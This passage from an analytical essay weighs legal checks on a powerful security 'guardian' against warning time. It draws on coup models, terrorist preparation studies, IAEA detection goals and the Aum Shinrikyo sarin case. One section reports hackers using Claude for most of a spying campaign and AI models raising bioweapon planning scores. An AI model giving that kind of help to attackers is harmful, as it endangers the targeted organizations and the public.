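Such comparisons are also easy to misread. Countries with strong courts tend to be richer and have better-trained police, which could explain why they suffer less terrorism. A government may suspend legal protections because it faces a serious threat, which would make the suspension look like the cause of the attacks. Dictatorships, on the other hand, can hide attacks, which would make them look safer than they are. The evidence makes it hard to claim that legal limits generally cause severe harm to counterterrorism,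 but it doesn't show that adding more would prevent attacks.

### Will the army obey?

Research on armies tests whether a stronger guardian is harder to control. The *guardianship dilemma* is that an army strong enough to protect a government is also strong enough to overthrow it. *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) reports that coups caused more than two thirds of unconstitutional leadership changes in dictatorships between 1945 and 2002.

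McMahon and Slantchev argue that the usual reasoning leaves out what happens after the coup. A general who seizes power still has to defeat the enemy that the army was built to fight. If *q* is the army's chance of defeating that enemy, *w* the chance that a coup succeeds, *b* the value of the general's present position and *c* the cost of a coup, with ruling the country worth 1, then:

- Staying loyal is worth *qb*.
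- Attempting a coup is worth *qw* − *c*.

Suppose ruling is worth 1 to a general and the general's present position is worth 0.5. A coup would succeed 80 percent of the time, but attempting one subtracts 0.1 from its value. If the army would defeat the enemy two times in three, loyalty is worth about 0.33 and a coup about 0.43, so the general rebels. If the army would win only one time in four, loyalty is worth 0.125 and a coup 0.10, so the general stays loyal. With these numbers, the general stays loyal only if the army would lose to the enemy at least two times in three.

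In this model, a ruler who knows how serious the threat is can always prevent a coup, but sometimes only by giving the army less than it needs to fight the enemy. The dilemma remains because keeping the army obedient can weaken the country's defense.

The problem gets worse when the general knows more about the threat than the ruler does. A ruler who underestimates the threat will give the army too little to meet it, and one who overestimates it will give the army extra resources that the general will use for a coup. A guardian's overseers are likely to be in the ruler's position, because they usually learn about threats from the guardian. McMahon and Slantchev find that the dilemma weakens as the ruler's and the general's estimates of the threat converge, which is a good reason to give overseers their own threat analysts.

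Paine (2022), in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, points out that an army can be disloyal without staging a coup, by refusing to fight when a rebellion or popular uprising threatens the dictator. Capable armies often survive a change of regime, so they have little reason to save the ruler. Paine argues that this is the main reason dictators fear capable armies, and that only a radical movement that threatens the whole ruling elite makes such an army loyal.

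The guardian's officers would have a strong reason to stop an attack with engineered pathogens, which would threaten them and their families, but that wouldn't give them a reason to obey a judge. Both papers are about loyalty to whoever is in power, which isn't the same as accountability. An army that always obeyed a president could help that president ignore the courts, and soldiers might protect the public by refusing to fire on peaceful protesters.

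### Rare and extreme attacks

The threat of a rare catastrophe would also do little to keep a guardian loyal. If the chance of a catastrophic attack is 0.5 percent a year, someone who seizes control of the guardian has a 99.5 percent chance of avoiding one in the first year. In the numerical example, that makes a coup worth about 0.70 and loyalty about 0.50. A threat keeps an army loyal only if the army expects to face it soon and will probably lose to it.

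Dragu's result about privacy depends on the attackers responding to incentives. If they put in the same effort however hard an attack is to prepare, then reducing privacy gives the agency no reason to search less. Searching becomes easier, so the agency does more of it and attacks become less likely. That would favor a strong guardian, but the people in Bostrom's apocalyptic residual may not be attackers of this kind. They don't care about punishment, which the model doesn't include. Its terrorists respond to how hard an attack is to prepare and how likely it is to work, and even someone who is willing to die may not want to spend a year on a plot that will probably fail.

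Making the agency care more about attacks makes them much less likely but doesn't remove the problem. If an attack is ten times as bad for the agency in the numerical example, the chance of one falls to about 0.2 percent with strong protections, 0.8 percent with moderate ones and 1.8 percent with weak ones. The risk now rises at every step as protections weaken.

Dragu and Polborn's argument applies to a pathogen attack only if somebody is in a position to notice the plot. A microbiologist working alone may not belong to any community that the government is alienating, though colleagues and laboratory suppliers might still see something odd. Elections would also work differently, because almost every term would pass without a catastrophic attack. The executive may therefore be more tempted to neglect the threat than to overreact to it, and limits on harshness don't help with neglect.

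The cross-country data can't settle any of this, because they contain no attack on the scale of civilization. If the yearly risk of such an attack had been 0.5 percent for the past 80 years, the chance of seeing none would have been 67 percent. At a yearly risk of 2 percent, it would still have been 20 percent. The absence of such attacks is therefore weak evidence about the size of the risk, and even weaker evidence about whether legal limits raised or lowered it.

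Dragu and Polborn think officials should have to show that their discretionary powers improve security. That seems reasonable for ordinary terrorism, since there are attacks to count. No government could meet that standard for a catastrophe that has never happened, but it could run exercises in which testers pretend to prepare an attack, and compare how many testers the guardian catches with and without a particular limit.

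## Warning time: how long there is to decide

Testers who pretend to prepare an attack can measure whether a guardian notices them and when. The timing matters because a guardian that spots a plot and has only an hour left to stop it can't wait for a committee to meet. *Warning time* is the interval between the first usable sign of an attack and the last moment when anyone can stop it.

Most attacks go through five stages: someone forms an intention, acquires materials and skills, produces a weapon, and delivers it, and then the weapon takes effect. Warning time depends on which stage gives the first sign and how late intervention can still work. A bombing can only be stopped before the explosion, but a quarantine can still limit an epidemic after someone has released the pathogen.

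A warning sign is useful only if somebody understands it. *Pre-Incident Indicators*, part of a US military training course, notes that late signs such as rehearsals and surveillance of the target normally give the shortest warning, and that victims often notice but misjudge them. The American general Frederick Kroesen saw two people following him on a motorcycle three days in a row before the Red Army Faction attacked him. Someone poisoned the guard dogs at the Dominican embassy in Colombia shortly before M-19 guerrillas seized it.

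A check fits a threat if:

warning time > time to decide + time to act

Time to decide includes gathering the evidence, presenting it and getting an answer. Suppose the first usable sign comes ten days before an attack and police need two days to find and arrest the plotters. A court that rules within five days would leave three days to spare, but a committee that meets once a month would be too slow. Whether the need for speed rules out a check, as the dilemma claims, therefore depends on the check and the threat.

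### Faster checks or earlier detection

A slow check can fit if the guardian detects plots earlier. A day gained through earlier detection is worth as much as a day saved in court, but it usually means watching more innocent people, because early preparations look like ordinary life. In this invented example, police again need two days to act:

| First sign the guardian uses | Days before attack | Innocent people who show it | Days left for a check |
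|---|---|---|---|
| Buying a common laboratory supply | 90 | 50,000 | 88 |
| Buying an unusual combination of supplies | 30 | 2,000 | 28 |
| Scouting a target | 5 | 40 | 3 |

If approval takes ten days, the guardian has to start from the unusual purchases and investigate 2,000 innocent people. If approval takes one day, the guardian can wait until someone scouts a target and investigate only 40. So people who care about privacy have a reason to want judges on call at night. Many legal systems already let officers act first in an emergency and seek approval soon afterwards.

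Waiting is riskier, though, because some plotters won't scout the target at all. Starting early also slows the check down. One judge who spends an hour on each of 2,000 suspects will need about a year.

### Threats that leave minutes

A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and one from a nearby submarine takes less. After officers detect and assess a launch and brief the president, the president may have ten minutes or less to decide whether to fire American land-based missiles before the incoming ones destroy them, and no legislature could debate the question in that time.

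Even a few minutes can be enough to check a warning against other sensors. On November 9, 1979, computers at the North American air defense command showed a massive Soviet attack because someone had fed a training scenario into the live system. Officers compared the display with satellite and radar data, which showed no missiles.

The political scientist Peter Feaver described the underlying problem in *Guarding the Guardians* (1992) as the always/never dilemma. Nuclear weapons should always work when a legitimate leader orders their use, and never go off by accident or without authority. Locks and codes help prevent accidental or unauthorized use, but a lock that jams or a code that doesn't arrive could also block a legitimate order. The United States imposes many such controls on the crews who handle the weapons, but none of them lets anyone veto the president.

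That was still the position in 2026. Resistbot's *One Person Can Start a Nuclear War*, a petition to Congress, supports a bill that would restrict the first use of nuclear weapons while preserving the ability to retaliate, and complains that the bill has no Republican cosponsors. During the war in Iran, Slovic and McDermott (2026) argued in *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'* that the president showed psychological traits that can lead to unwise use of nuclear weapons. Klippenstein (2026), in *Trump's Finger Gets Closer to Nuclear Button*, quoted a Pentagon undersecretary's testimony that the department was "increasing [nuclear] options available to the President".

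The warning-time test supports the distinction in the bill. A president who wants to use nuclear weapons first usually chooses when to do it, so Congress would have time to vote. The hard case is a strike on enemy missiles that seem about to launch.

Even for retaliation, the deadline results partly from how the United States has arranged its forces. Missile submarines at sea would survive a first strike, so a president could use them to retaliate hours or days after the explosions. The ten-minute deadline applies only to firing the land-based missiles before they are hit. A country can sometimes gain time to decide by reducing the harm from deciding late, even if it detects an attack no sooner.

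Some cyberattacks happen too fast for people to decide how to respond. In January 2003, the Slammer worm, a program that copied itself from one computer to the next, infected more than 90 percent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes, as David Moore and colleagues calculated in *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003). At first the number of infected machines doubled about every 8.5 seconds. But Microsoft had published a fix for the flaw the worm exploited, and network operators had six months to install it before the attack.

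Overseers can still check a defense that has to act within seconds if they approve the rule it follows in advance. A regulator could let a network cut off machines that behave in a specified way, then examine the logs afterwards. Holmes recommends practiced rules of this kind for emergencies. Such a rule works less well against an attack that its writers didn't imagine.

### Plots that take months

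Terrorist plots usually leave more time. *Pre-Incident Indicators of Terrorist Incidents* (Smith, Damphousse and Roberts, 2006) studied when and where groups in the United States prepared their attacks. On average, a group's first known activity came about 40 months before its attack. Planning for the particular attack typically began 54 to 99 days before it, and preparations tended to end with a flurry of activity in the last day or so.

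Preparation times vary widely around the averages. *Research Reveals Patterns of Terrorist Preparation* (2008), an account of the same research, describes 21 incidents by an environmental group called The Family. Although about 20 people belonged to the conspiracy, 85 percent of their preparations took place within six days of the attack. International terrorists tended to need more than six months. Complicated attacks generally take longer to prepare. The Oklahoma City bombers, for example, were gathering materials about seven months before they struck in April 1995.

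If police need two days to act, a plot like The Family's leaves at most about four days for a decision, and only if somebody notices the first preparations immediately. A plot that takes six months could leave time for several rounds of review.

Freeman, Tucker and Merten (2010), in *Pathways to Terror*, set out to time each phase of a plot separately, because a sign three to six months before an attack has different uses from one two or three days before. They found that networking could begin up to 30 months before an attack, while operational planning fell within the last six months. An early sign lets police keep watching a group and learn who else belongs to it, whereas a late one may force them to arrest people before they have enough evidence for a trial.

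All these figures are upper limits on warning time, because investigators worked out the dates afterwards, when they already knew who the attackers were. At the time, a plotter's first meeting looked like any other meeting. *Indicators of terrorist intent and capability* (Schuurman, 2015) found many possible indicators across seven phases of preparation in seven jihadist cases, but it is much easier to find such signs in a known plot than to detect a plot from them. Police often learn of a plot through a tip, which can arrive at any stage.

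### Slow weapons and slow alarms

Biological weapons have so far been slow to make. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with the nerve agent sarin in 1995, began trying to make biological weapons in 1990. It had millions of dollars, and a man with doctoral training in virology led the work. Bleek concludes in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that the cult probably never obtained a harmful strain of either of the two agents it seriously pursued, and that it would have struggled with the later steps even if it had.

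The Japanese authorities had useful evidence before the subway attack but didn't act on it. When the cult sprayed a foul-smelling liquid from the roof of one of its buildings in 1993, neighbors complained and police collected samples, but nobody tested them until after the attack. Police could have tested the samples sooner without any new powers. They also found traces of sarin near one of the cult's sites 124 days before the attack.

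Bleek warns that Aum was often inept and that a later group might do better. One failed program is also weak evidence about how long a competent one would take. But Aum's program shows that years of effort, large purchases and even open-air releases can precede a successful attack, and each is a chance to intervene.

The release of a pathogen can go unnoticed for days or weeks. In the United States, someone mailed the first anthrax letters around September 18, 2001, and doctors diagnosed the first case on October 4. In 1984, followers of Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh made 751 people ill by contaminating salad bars in Oregon, and officials took about a year to establish that the contamination was deliberate.

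During an outbreak of a contagious disease, the harm from delay grows steadily, with no single deadline by which a check must be finished. If cases double every four days, waiting one day for approval to impose a quarantine increases the number of cases by about 19 percent, and waiting a week multiplies it by about 3.4. A court's review might be worth a one-day wait, especially if it prevents needless quarantines, but it probably isn't worth waiting a week.

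### An agency built around warning time

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear material to check that governments aren't diverting it to weapons. Under its standard agreement with states, inspections are meant to achieve "timely detection" of the diversion of "significant quantities" of material, and to deter diversion through the risk of early detection. The agreement doesn't define those terms. In 1977, an advisory group of technical experts proposed numbers for both as provisional guidelines for planning inspections (Cochran 2005, *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*).

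A significant quantity is roughly the amount from which nobody can rule out making a bomb, which is 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The experts then asked how long a state would need to turn each kind of material into finished metal parts for a weapon. They assumed that it had already built the necessary facilities, tested its methods and made every other component. The agency's detection goals correspond roughly to those conversion times:

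| Material | Estimated conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials in unirradiated compounds or mixtures | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium, and thorium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The conversion times are from the IAEA's current safeguards glossary, published in 2022. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) still used the one-month goal for highly enriched uranium in February 2026. The other two goals come from the 2001 edition of the glossary. The goals are baselines, because the agency can allow longer intervals in countries where it has concluded there is no undeclared nuclear material, and it now plans inspections country by country.

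The agency mostly watches material, so it can detect a diversion earlier without watching more people. Inspectors can also measure a sample of *n* = *N*(1 − *β*<sup>1/*D*</sup>) containers out of *N*, where *β* is the acceptable chance of missing a diversion and *D* is the number of containers a thief would have to empty to get a significant quantity. If a thief must empty ten of 100 containers, measuring 21 gives a 90 percent chance of picking at least one of the emptied ones. If one container holds enough, inspectors must measure 90 for the same chance. The agency generally sets the chance of a false alarm in its statistical tests at about 1 percent.

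Cochran thinks the seven-to-ten-day estimate is reasonable, because he estimates that Los Alamos made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. But he points out that the inspectors' detection goal is one month, so a state with everything else ready could finish its bomb parts about three weeks before they were due to notice. He adds that even a month is too short for diplomatic pressure to work, and that ten days wouldn't be long enough for the agency's staff to report to its board and the board to report to the UN Security Council. The system therefore doesn't give enough warning for the most dangerous materials.

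The failure is less serious than it looks, because the assumptions are deliberately pessimistic. Few states have everything else ready, and getting it ready takes years and produces other signs. Most governments can also be deterred, so a good chance of detection may stop them from trying, even if detection would come too late to stop the first bomb. Neither point is very reassuring about the apocalyptic residual.

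The other signs are useful only if somebody is looking for them. *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (Office of Technology Assessment, 1995) describes how inspectors discovered after the 1991 Gulf War that Iraq had run a large secret weapons program, some of it near research sites they were already visiting. The IAEA also doesn't always inspect on time. In 2000 it fully met its timeliness goals at 85 percent of the facilities with the most sensitive materials, according to the Washington think tank FDD (2017).

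Iran is an example of quick detection followed by slow action. On June 12, 2025, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on June 13, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that morning, and the agency withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month. In late July, the agency reminded Iran that a check of its highly enriched uranium was already overdue. The stockpile included 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 percent, or about ten significant quantities.

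By November 2026, 17 months after the bombing began, Iran had still not let inspectors return to any of the bombed sites. The IAEA didn't know exactly where Iran's new enrichment plant was, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). At a board meeting that month, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026).

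The agency can't tell whether Iran diverted the uranium. In satellite images, it saw regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel where Iran had stored some of it, and asked to go in. The power to force entry belongs to the agency's member governments, which disagree about using it. Better detection would not fix this, because the delay came after the agency saw the traffic.

### Does AI shorten preparation?

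AI could reduce warning time by helping attackers get through acquisition and production faster. The clearest evidence comes from hacking, where most of the preparation is writing and running software. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese government had used its Claude model for 80 to 90 percent of the work in a spying campaign against about 30 organizations, with people stepping in at only a few decision points. But Claude sometimes invented results, which slowed the hackers down.

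In biology, AI models have helped people more clearly with planning than with laboratory work. In a trial that Anthropic published in May 2025, people using Claude Opus 4 wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon that scored about two and a half times as high as plans by people who had only the internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested 153 beginners on real laboratory tasks. About 5 percent of those with AI models completed the core set of tasks, compared with about 7 percent of those with only the internet, a difference that could easily be chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks.

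The two trials are a poor guide to what AI can do now, because neither measured how much time AI would save a capable group and both used models far weaker than those available at the end of 2026. But their results suggest that AI speeds up planning before it speeds up hands-on work.

How much this matters depends on how much time there was to begin with. There is still plenty of time for a two-day check if AI cuts a six-month plot to three months, but not if it cuts a six-day plot to three days and police need two of those days to act. AI may also speed up the guardian and its overseers, for instance by assembling the evidence a judge needs, but it can't do much to shorten the time officers need to reach a building.

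### Hours, days or years

Bostrom's warning that there may be only hours or days to act is consistent with this record of slow preparation, because the two concern different intervals. His interval starts when a dangerous discovery becomes public, and it limits how long a society has to set up a guardian. He adds that it could be negative if people deny the danger or officials can't explain it without spreading it. The studies of terrorist plots measure how long one group takes to prepare, which limits how long an existing guardian has to get approval.

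A short interval like the one Bostrom describes doesn't mean that the guardian, once built, must act without anyone's consent. For example, if a blogger explains how to make a new weapon that takes two months to build, a court can still review each case before the guardian acts.

Checks fail for lack of time only if the weapon is quick to make, as in the easy nukes thought experiment, where there is almost nothing to acquire or produce. Bostrom himself thinks some such technologies would be hard to use at first and would need special equipment, so only specialists might be able to use them for several years. During those years, closer screening of job applicants at certain laboratories could reduce the risk.

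The historical record suggests that attacks are slow to prepare even when they are quick to carry out. But that record covers only weapons that were hard to make, so an easier one might be prepared quickly. For most present threats, a guardian that noticed the plot reasonably early would have time for a check that takes a day or two. Missile warnings and self-spreading software are the main exceptions.

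A sudden discovery could also overwhelm the checks by prompting many plots at once. Suppose all 8,000 people in Bostrom's estimate of the apocalyptic residual started preparing in the same week, and a judge needed an hour to review each case. About 200 judges working 40 hours each could review them all that week. If there were also a hundred innocent suspects for every plotter, the work would take about 20,000 judges.

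## Aum Shinrikyo: what legal restraint cost

A guardian that has enough time for a check may still use the time badly. On November 16, 1994, a laboratory reported sarin near one of Aum Shinrikyo's sites. The Japanese police didn't search the site in the 124 days between that report and the subway attack. People who think legal restraint lets mass killers through can cite this case, so it matters what held the police back.

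### The group

Shoko Asahara founded Aum as a yoga school in 1984 and turned it into an apocalyptic religious movement, which never had more than about 10,000 members. In 1989 it became a religious corporation, which gave it tax advantages and let it own property and run businesses. Mullins (1997) explains in *The Political and Legal Response to Aum-Related Violence in Japan* that the 1951 law on religious corporations put particular emphasis on protecting religious freedom, after the government had suppressed religious groups in the 1930s and 1940s.

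In November 1989, Aum members murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer who represented worried parents of members, along with his wife and baby son. The family seemed to have vanished. Police had an Aum badge from the family's home and a tip from a follower, but they didn't solve the case until after the subway attack.

In *Aum Shinrikyo* (2012), Danzig, Sageman and colleagues drew on key insiders to study the group's weapons programs and the difficulties it met. Its chemical program succeeded, unlike its biological one. Asahara ordered research on sarin in 1993, and by the end of 1994 the group had stored about 20 liters.

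### From Matsumoto to the subway

On June 27, 1994, Aum released sarin in a residential area of Matsumoto, killing eight people and injuring more than 600. Three judges who lived nearby were about to rule on a land dispute involving the group. The gas put one of them in hospital, and the court postponed its ruling.

At the time, Takashi Kakimi headed the Criminal Affairs Bureau at the National Police Agency, which coordinates Japan's prefectural forces. He said almost nothing about the investigation for nearly three decades, then described it in a book and in interviews for The Asahi Shimbun's *Ex-NPA official regrets allowing Aum cult to ‘go on the offensive’* (2025).

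The early detective work went fairly well. Schreiber (2026) reports in *Could the Aum Supreme Truth's deadly attack on the Tokyo subway have been averted?* that within a month of the Matsumoto attack, the Nagano police had traced purchases of sarin ingredients to an Aum front company. The Kanagawa police, who were looking for the Sakamotos, found a mention of sarin in an Aum newsletter that predated the attack. In late September they passed on a complaint about fumes that had killed plants near Aum's complex in Yamanashi. On October 7 the agency ordered soil samples, and a detective collected some while posing as a hiker picking wild vegetables. The laboratory result came 40 days later.

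The police then spent the 124 days before the subway attack as follows:

| Period | Days | What the police did |
|---|---|---|
| November 16–25 | 9 | Kakimi's bureau drew up a plan to search Aum sites within two to three months, with 600 investigators |
| November 25–December 15 | 20 | Senior officials met for an hour on the last day and judged a search premature |
| December 15–February 24 | 71 | The bureau kept investigating, then decided to search in early March with about 3,000 investigators |
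| February 24–March 17 | 21 | Aum abducted a notary office employee in Tokyo on February 28. The Tokyo police joined the case, and the two forces effectively settled on March 22 |
| March 17–20 | 3 | Officials met again on March 19 and disagreed about the arrangements |

On the morning of March 20, Aum members punctured bags of sarin on five rush-hour subway trains. They killed 13 people and injured about 6,000, and a fourteenth victim died in 2020. According to Japan's Ministry of Justice, Asahara ordered the attack to block a police search he was expecting. The police searched Aum's sites two days later, as planned.

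The police planned their search for only 22 days after the Tokyo abduction. If they had moved that fast after the laboratory result, they would have searched on December 8, which was 102 days before the attack. They therefore had ample warning time, even though they needed warrants.

If the police had tried to search earlier, in December, Aum might have heard they were coming and used the 20 liters of sarin it still had. On January 1, 1995, the newspaper *Yomiuri Shimbun* reported the soil finding on its front page. Asahara had the stock destroyed, and his followers hid the production plant behind a statue of Shiva. They later made the subway sarin from ingredients they hadn't managed to dispose of. The story warned the group that the police were close, but it may also have made the subway attack smaller.

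### Delays that wider powers might have prevented

Kakimi blames a lack of evidence. The November plan relied on allegations that Aum had held two people against their will, a former nurse in Yamanashi and an innkeeper in Miyazaki, but the police didn't have enough evidence to arrest the suspects in either case. A report on the website of Japan's Cabinet Office says that six cases could have justified some kind of search, but that the legal grounds for searching every site were thin. A force that didn't need legal grounds could have gone in on November 17. This is the best evidence that legal restraint led to deaths.

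But Kakimi also says the police could have searched before completing their investigations, because they already suspected that Aum had sarin. Their searches on March 22 suggest he is right. According to *Day 1*, part of a chronicle written at the time, 2,500 officers searched 25 sites after obtaining an arrest warrant for one man suspected of the Tokyo kidnapping. They took away thousands of gallons of chemicals and about $4 million in cash and gold, none of it with any apparent link to him. Foreign news agencies questioned whether this was legal. Before the subway attack, the police had already planned to rely on the kidnapping, so they weren't just taking advantage of the public's fear afterwards.

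The Tokyo case was probably stronger than the earlier ones, since the police had a named suspect they could arrest. Even so, senior police officials decided against a search on December 15. Kakimi's account in the *Asahi* mentions no judge who turned down a warrant.

Japan also had no law against producing or possessing sarin until May 1, 1995, according to *Day 41* of the same chronicle. If Japan had passed one a year earlier, the soil test would have been evidence of a crime at that site, and the police could have asked for a warrant to look for sarin instead of building a case about a nurse. An earlier law would have made a search much easier without taking any power away from judges.

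Jurisdiction was the other legal obstacle. *Why Couldn't the Subway Gas Attacks Be Prevented?*, a review of Kakimi's book, explains that only the Nagano, Yamanashi and Kanagawa forces could investigate Aum, because the group had committed no known crime in Tokyo. The National Police Agency wanted Tokyo's elite investigators, who had the people and equipment for a large search, but couldn't use them until the February abduction. The reviewer adds that the prefectural forces worked separately without talking to each other. A single national force would have avoided these problems, which gives some support to the claim that a guardian needs to be centralized. It doesn't support freeing the guardian from judges, because a national force can still be required to get warrants.

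Jurisdiction can't explain the whole delay either. On February 24, four days before the abduction brought the Tokyo police into the case, Kakimi's bureau decided to search in early March. The date then slipped by about two weeks. The Tokyo police wanted to search sites in the capital early, while the agency wanted to search those sites and the Yamanashi complex at the same time.

Evidence and jurisdiction together could plausibly account for a delay of at most 75 days, from the December meeting to the Tokyo abduction. Even that assumes officials would have ordered a search in December if the law had let them, and much of what Kakimi describes suggests they would not have.

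### Delays that had little to do with the law

"We didn't expect an attack," Kakimi told The Japan Times. His colleagues seem to have treated Aum as a set of past crimes to solve. Waiting for a better case makes sense if you expect nothing terrible to happen in the meantime. Officials who see no urgency may not move faster even if the law allows it. Kakimi speaks of the police's "indecision".

The police also feared, with good reason, that their officers might be killed raiding a sarin plant. After Matsumoto, the Tokyo police ordered protective suits to the army's specification, and the first 64 arrived on March 18, according to a memoir by an officer in the force's equipment section. The army already had plenty. On March 19, its chemical school, whose staff had learned of the job only the day before, brought 400 masks and suits to a base near Tokyo and trained 400 riot police in about half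 a day. That was little preparation for a nerve agent, but the police could have had the same training in December. They lacked equipment and someone to ask the army for it, and limits on their legal powers caused neither problem.

In Matsumoto, the Nagano police focused on an innocent local man, the first person to report the gas. This drew attention away from other explanations and contributed to a missed attack. Wider powers could easily have made the mistake worse. If the police could have held him indefinitely, they might have extracted a confession and closed the case.

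Kakimi's book also reveals that six Aum followers were serving in the Tokyo police. Somebody may have told the group about the search, but nobody has shown that these six did. In an interview reposted as WWRN's *Aum tip preceded attack*, Takaji Kunimatsu, then the national police chief, said the police heard a few days before the attack that Aum expected a search on March 22 and might do something in response. He thought the tip was too vague to act on, and said sending out officers as a precaution "was not an option". His interviewer, Shizue Takahashi, whose husband died in the attack, replied that the police already knew about the sarin and could have imagined that Aum would use it.

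If Aum learned the date from a leak, the case supports the claim that a guardian needs secrecy. But the most likely leakers were police officers, not judges or legislators. The planned operation grew from 600 investigators to about 3,000, which meant many more people could leak it. A larger and more powerful guardian would have the same problem unless it screened its staff better.

### Did deference to religion decide it?

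The Cabinet Office report says it is hard to deny that Aum's religious status weakened investigators' resolve. Its author worked at the army's chemical school and was judging the police from outside, but the judgment is believable. Many Japanese remembered what the wartime police had done to religious groups. Aum also fought back in court, filing more than 60 lawsuits within 18 months of gaining its status. An investigator who moved against it on weak evidence could expect accusations of persecution and probably a lawsuit.

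On this view, legal restraint did a lot of harm even though no rule stopped the police, because officials stayed well within the legal limits to avoid trouble. Such caution is hard to measure, and it could persist even if the law changed, because officials may still worry about looking like persecutors.

David Kaplan, an investigative journalist who co-wrote a book about Aum, takes nearly the opposite view. He told Schreiber that the authorities "failed at almost every turn" and didn't follow up complaints of fraud, intimidation, kidnapping and even murder. Police anywhere can investigate those crimes, whatever the suspect believes. Yuji Nakamura, a lawyer for the victims and their families, also blames a botched investigation. "It could have been prevented," he said in ABC News' *30 years after deadly Tokyo subway gassing*.

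The police had already raided Aum's site in the village of Namino in October 1990, about a year after the group gained its religious status. They searched it over land-use violations and arrested members, according to an official history on the Ministry of Justice's website. Religious status did not legally prevent a search, and the police were willing to conduct one over land permits.

Kaplan's view is therefore stronger, at least for the months after the laboratory result. By then the police had evidence from a sarin attack, chemical purchases and contaminated soil, and they knew how dangerous the group was. Deference better explains the years before Matsumoto, when the evidence was weaker and a religious group could more easily dismiss complaints as prejudice.

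The 1990 raid also suggests that earlier police action carried risks. In the official history, Aum saw the raid and its own humiliating defeat in that year's parliamentary election as state oppression, which helped push it toward arming itself. This is a small real-world example of the effect Ćirković worries about, in which state pressure makes violent people more numerous or more determined. But Aum was already violent before the raid, as its members had murdered the Sakamotos.

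Aum was also unusually easy to notice because it had large buildings, angry neighbors, a newsletter and former members who talked. A police force with ordinary powers could have stopped it, but the same force might never have heard of six people working discreetly in a rented laboratory.

### After the attack

Once the police had decided to act, they made full use of their ordinary powers. In April, they arrested three members for trespassing after they parked in the garage of a building where Aum rented an office. The police used the charge to impound the car and search the office, according to the chronicle's entry for April 6. By May 16, they had arrested more than 200 members.

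In October 1995 a court dissolved Aum as a religious corporation, and the Tokyo High Court upheld the order in December. Aum lost its tax advantages, but members could still worship, meet and do business. According to *Law and Governance* (2026), a guide to Japanese religious law, courts have dissolved only three religious corporations for breaking the law, including one in March 2026.

The government then tried to outlaw the group. The Anti-Subversive Activities Law of 1952, written with communists in mind, would have let it stop members from recruiting, raising money or publishing their teachings. To use the law, the security agency had to persuade a separate body, the Public Security Commission, that Aum's violence was political and that more was likely. In January 1997 the commission unanimously refused, finding too little evidence of future danger.

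Mullins reports that critics suspected the agency of looking for a new purpose. It had existed since 1952 mainly to watch communists, and its staff had fallen from 2,000 to 1,750. Critics compared it with the wartime Special Police, which turned to religious groups after dealing with the communists and socialists. An institution whose budget depends on a threat has a reason to find one, but that doesn't show that the agency was wrong about Aum.

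The refusal to ban Aum doesn't seem to have led to any deaths. Its successors have not carried out another mass killing, even though for three years they faced neither a ban nor special surveillance. But the group was weak by then, with its leaders in custody and its assets frozen, so this is weak evidence about the risk of refusing to ban a group that is still strong.

In 1999, parliament passed a narrower law that applies only to groups that have committed indiscriminate mass murder. The commission can place such a group under surveillance for up to three years at a time. The group must report on its members and assets every three months, and officials may inspect its premises. The agency must ask the commission to impose surveillance, and the commission also considers the group's side before deciding.

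The surveillance is still in force. The agency asked for a ninth renewal on November 2, 2026, because the current term ends on January 31, 2027 (Nihon Jiji Shimbun, 2026). The commission had granted all eight earlier requests. Officials carried out 106 inspections in 15 prefectures between January 2024 and October 2026. The successor groups had about 1,600 members in January 2025, according to the agency's annual review. The agency says that Asahara, whom Japan executed in 2018, still has absolute influence over the groups.

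The commission has approved all eight renewals, which could mean that the danger persists or that the commission now approves them without real scrutiny. Aleph, the main successor group, has some power to avoid further penalties. The agency withdrew its first request for tighter restrictions after Aleph filed the missing reports. The commission granted the next eight requests, most recently on September 4, 2026, when it barred Aleph from using all or part of 15 properties and from accepting gifts for six months. Aleph can also go to court, although a court rejected its claim for damages in December 2024.

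Aleph has won in court at least once. In 2010 the Tokyo police announced that Aum followers had shot Kunimatsu, the national police chief, ten days after the subway attack, even though prosecutors had never charged anyone and the time limit for doing so had just expired. According to an anonymous site that records official misconduct in Japan, a court ordered the Tokyo government to pay Aleph one million yen and apologize, and in 2013 a higher court upheld the damages and called the announcement an abuse of power.

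Aum's crimes also led to tighter regulation of other religious groups. In December 1995, less than nine months after the attack, parliament changed the Religious Corporations Law to require every religious corporation to file annual reports on its officers and finances, and to let officials question its representatives. Many observers thought the ruling Liberal Democratic Party was targeting Soka Gakkai, a large Buddhist movement that supported the party's main rival. If they were right, politicians used the attack to gain powers over a political opponent that had no part in it.

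The historian Helen Hardacre has suggested that scholars may come to see the liberal years from 1945 to 1995 as a "brief, foreign-dictated abnormality" in Japan's long history of monitoring religion. In *The Neo-Nationalist Response to the Aum Crisis* (2012), Mullins argues that the damage went beyond religion, because the sense of crisis helped nationalist politicians pass measures on patriotism and education that had failed for decades. Aum wasn't the only cause of that sense of crisis, since an earthquake had devastated Kobe two months before the subway attack.

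The 1999 law targets one small movement, but its scope is still disputed. In its September 2026 decision, the commission found that Asahara's second son was secretly passing instructions to Aleph's leaders. He says he has never been a member, and he has sued the government over a March 2025 attempt to inspect his home, as Jiji Press reported in *Ex-Aum Leader's 2nd Son Seeks Damages from Govt* (2026).

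## Approval before action or review afterwards

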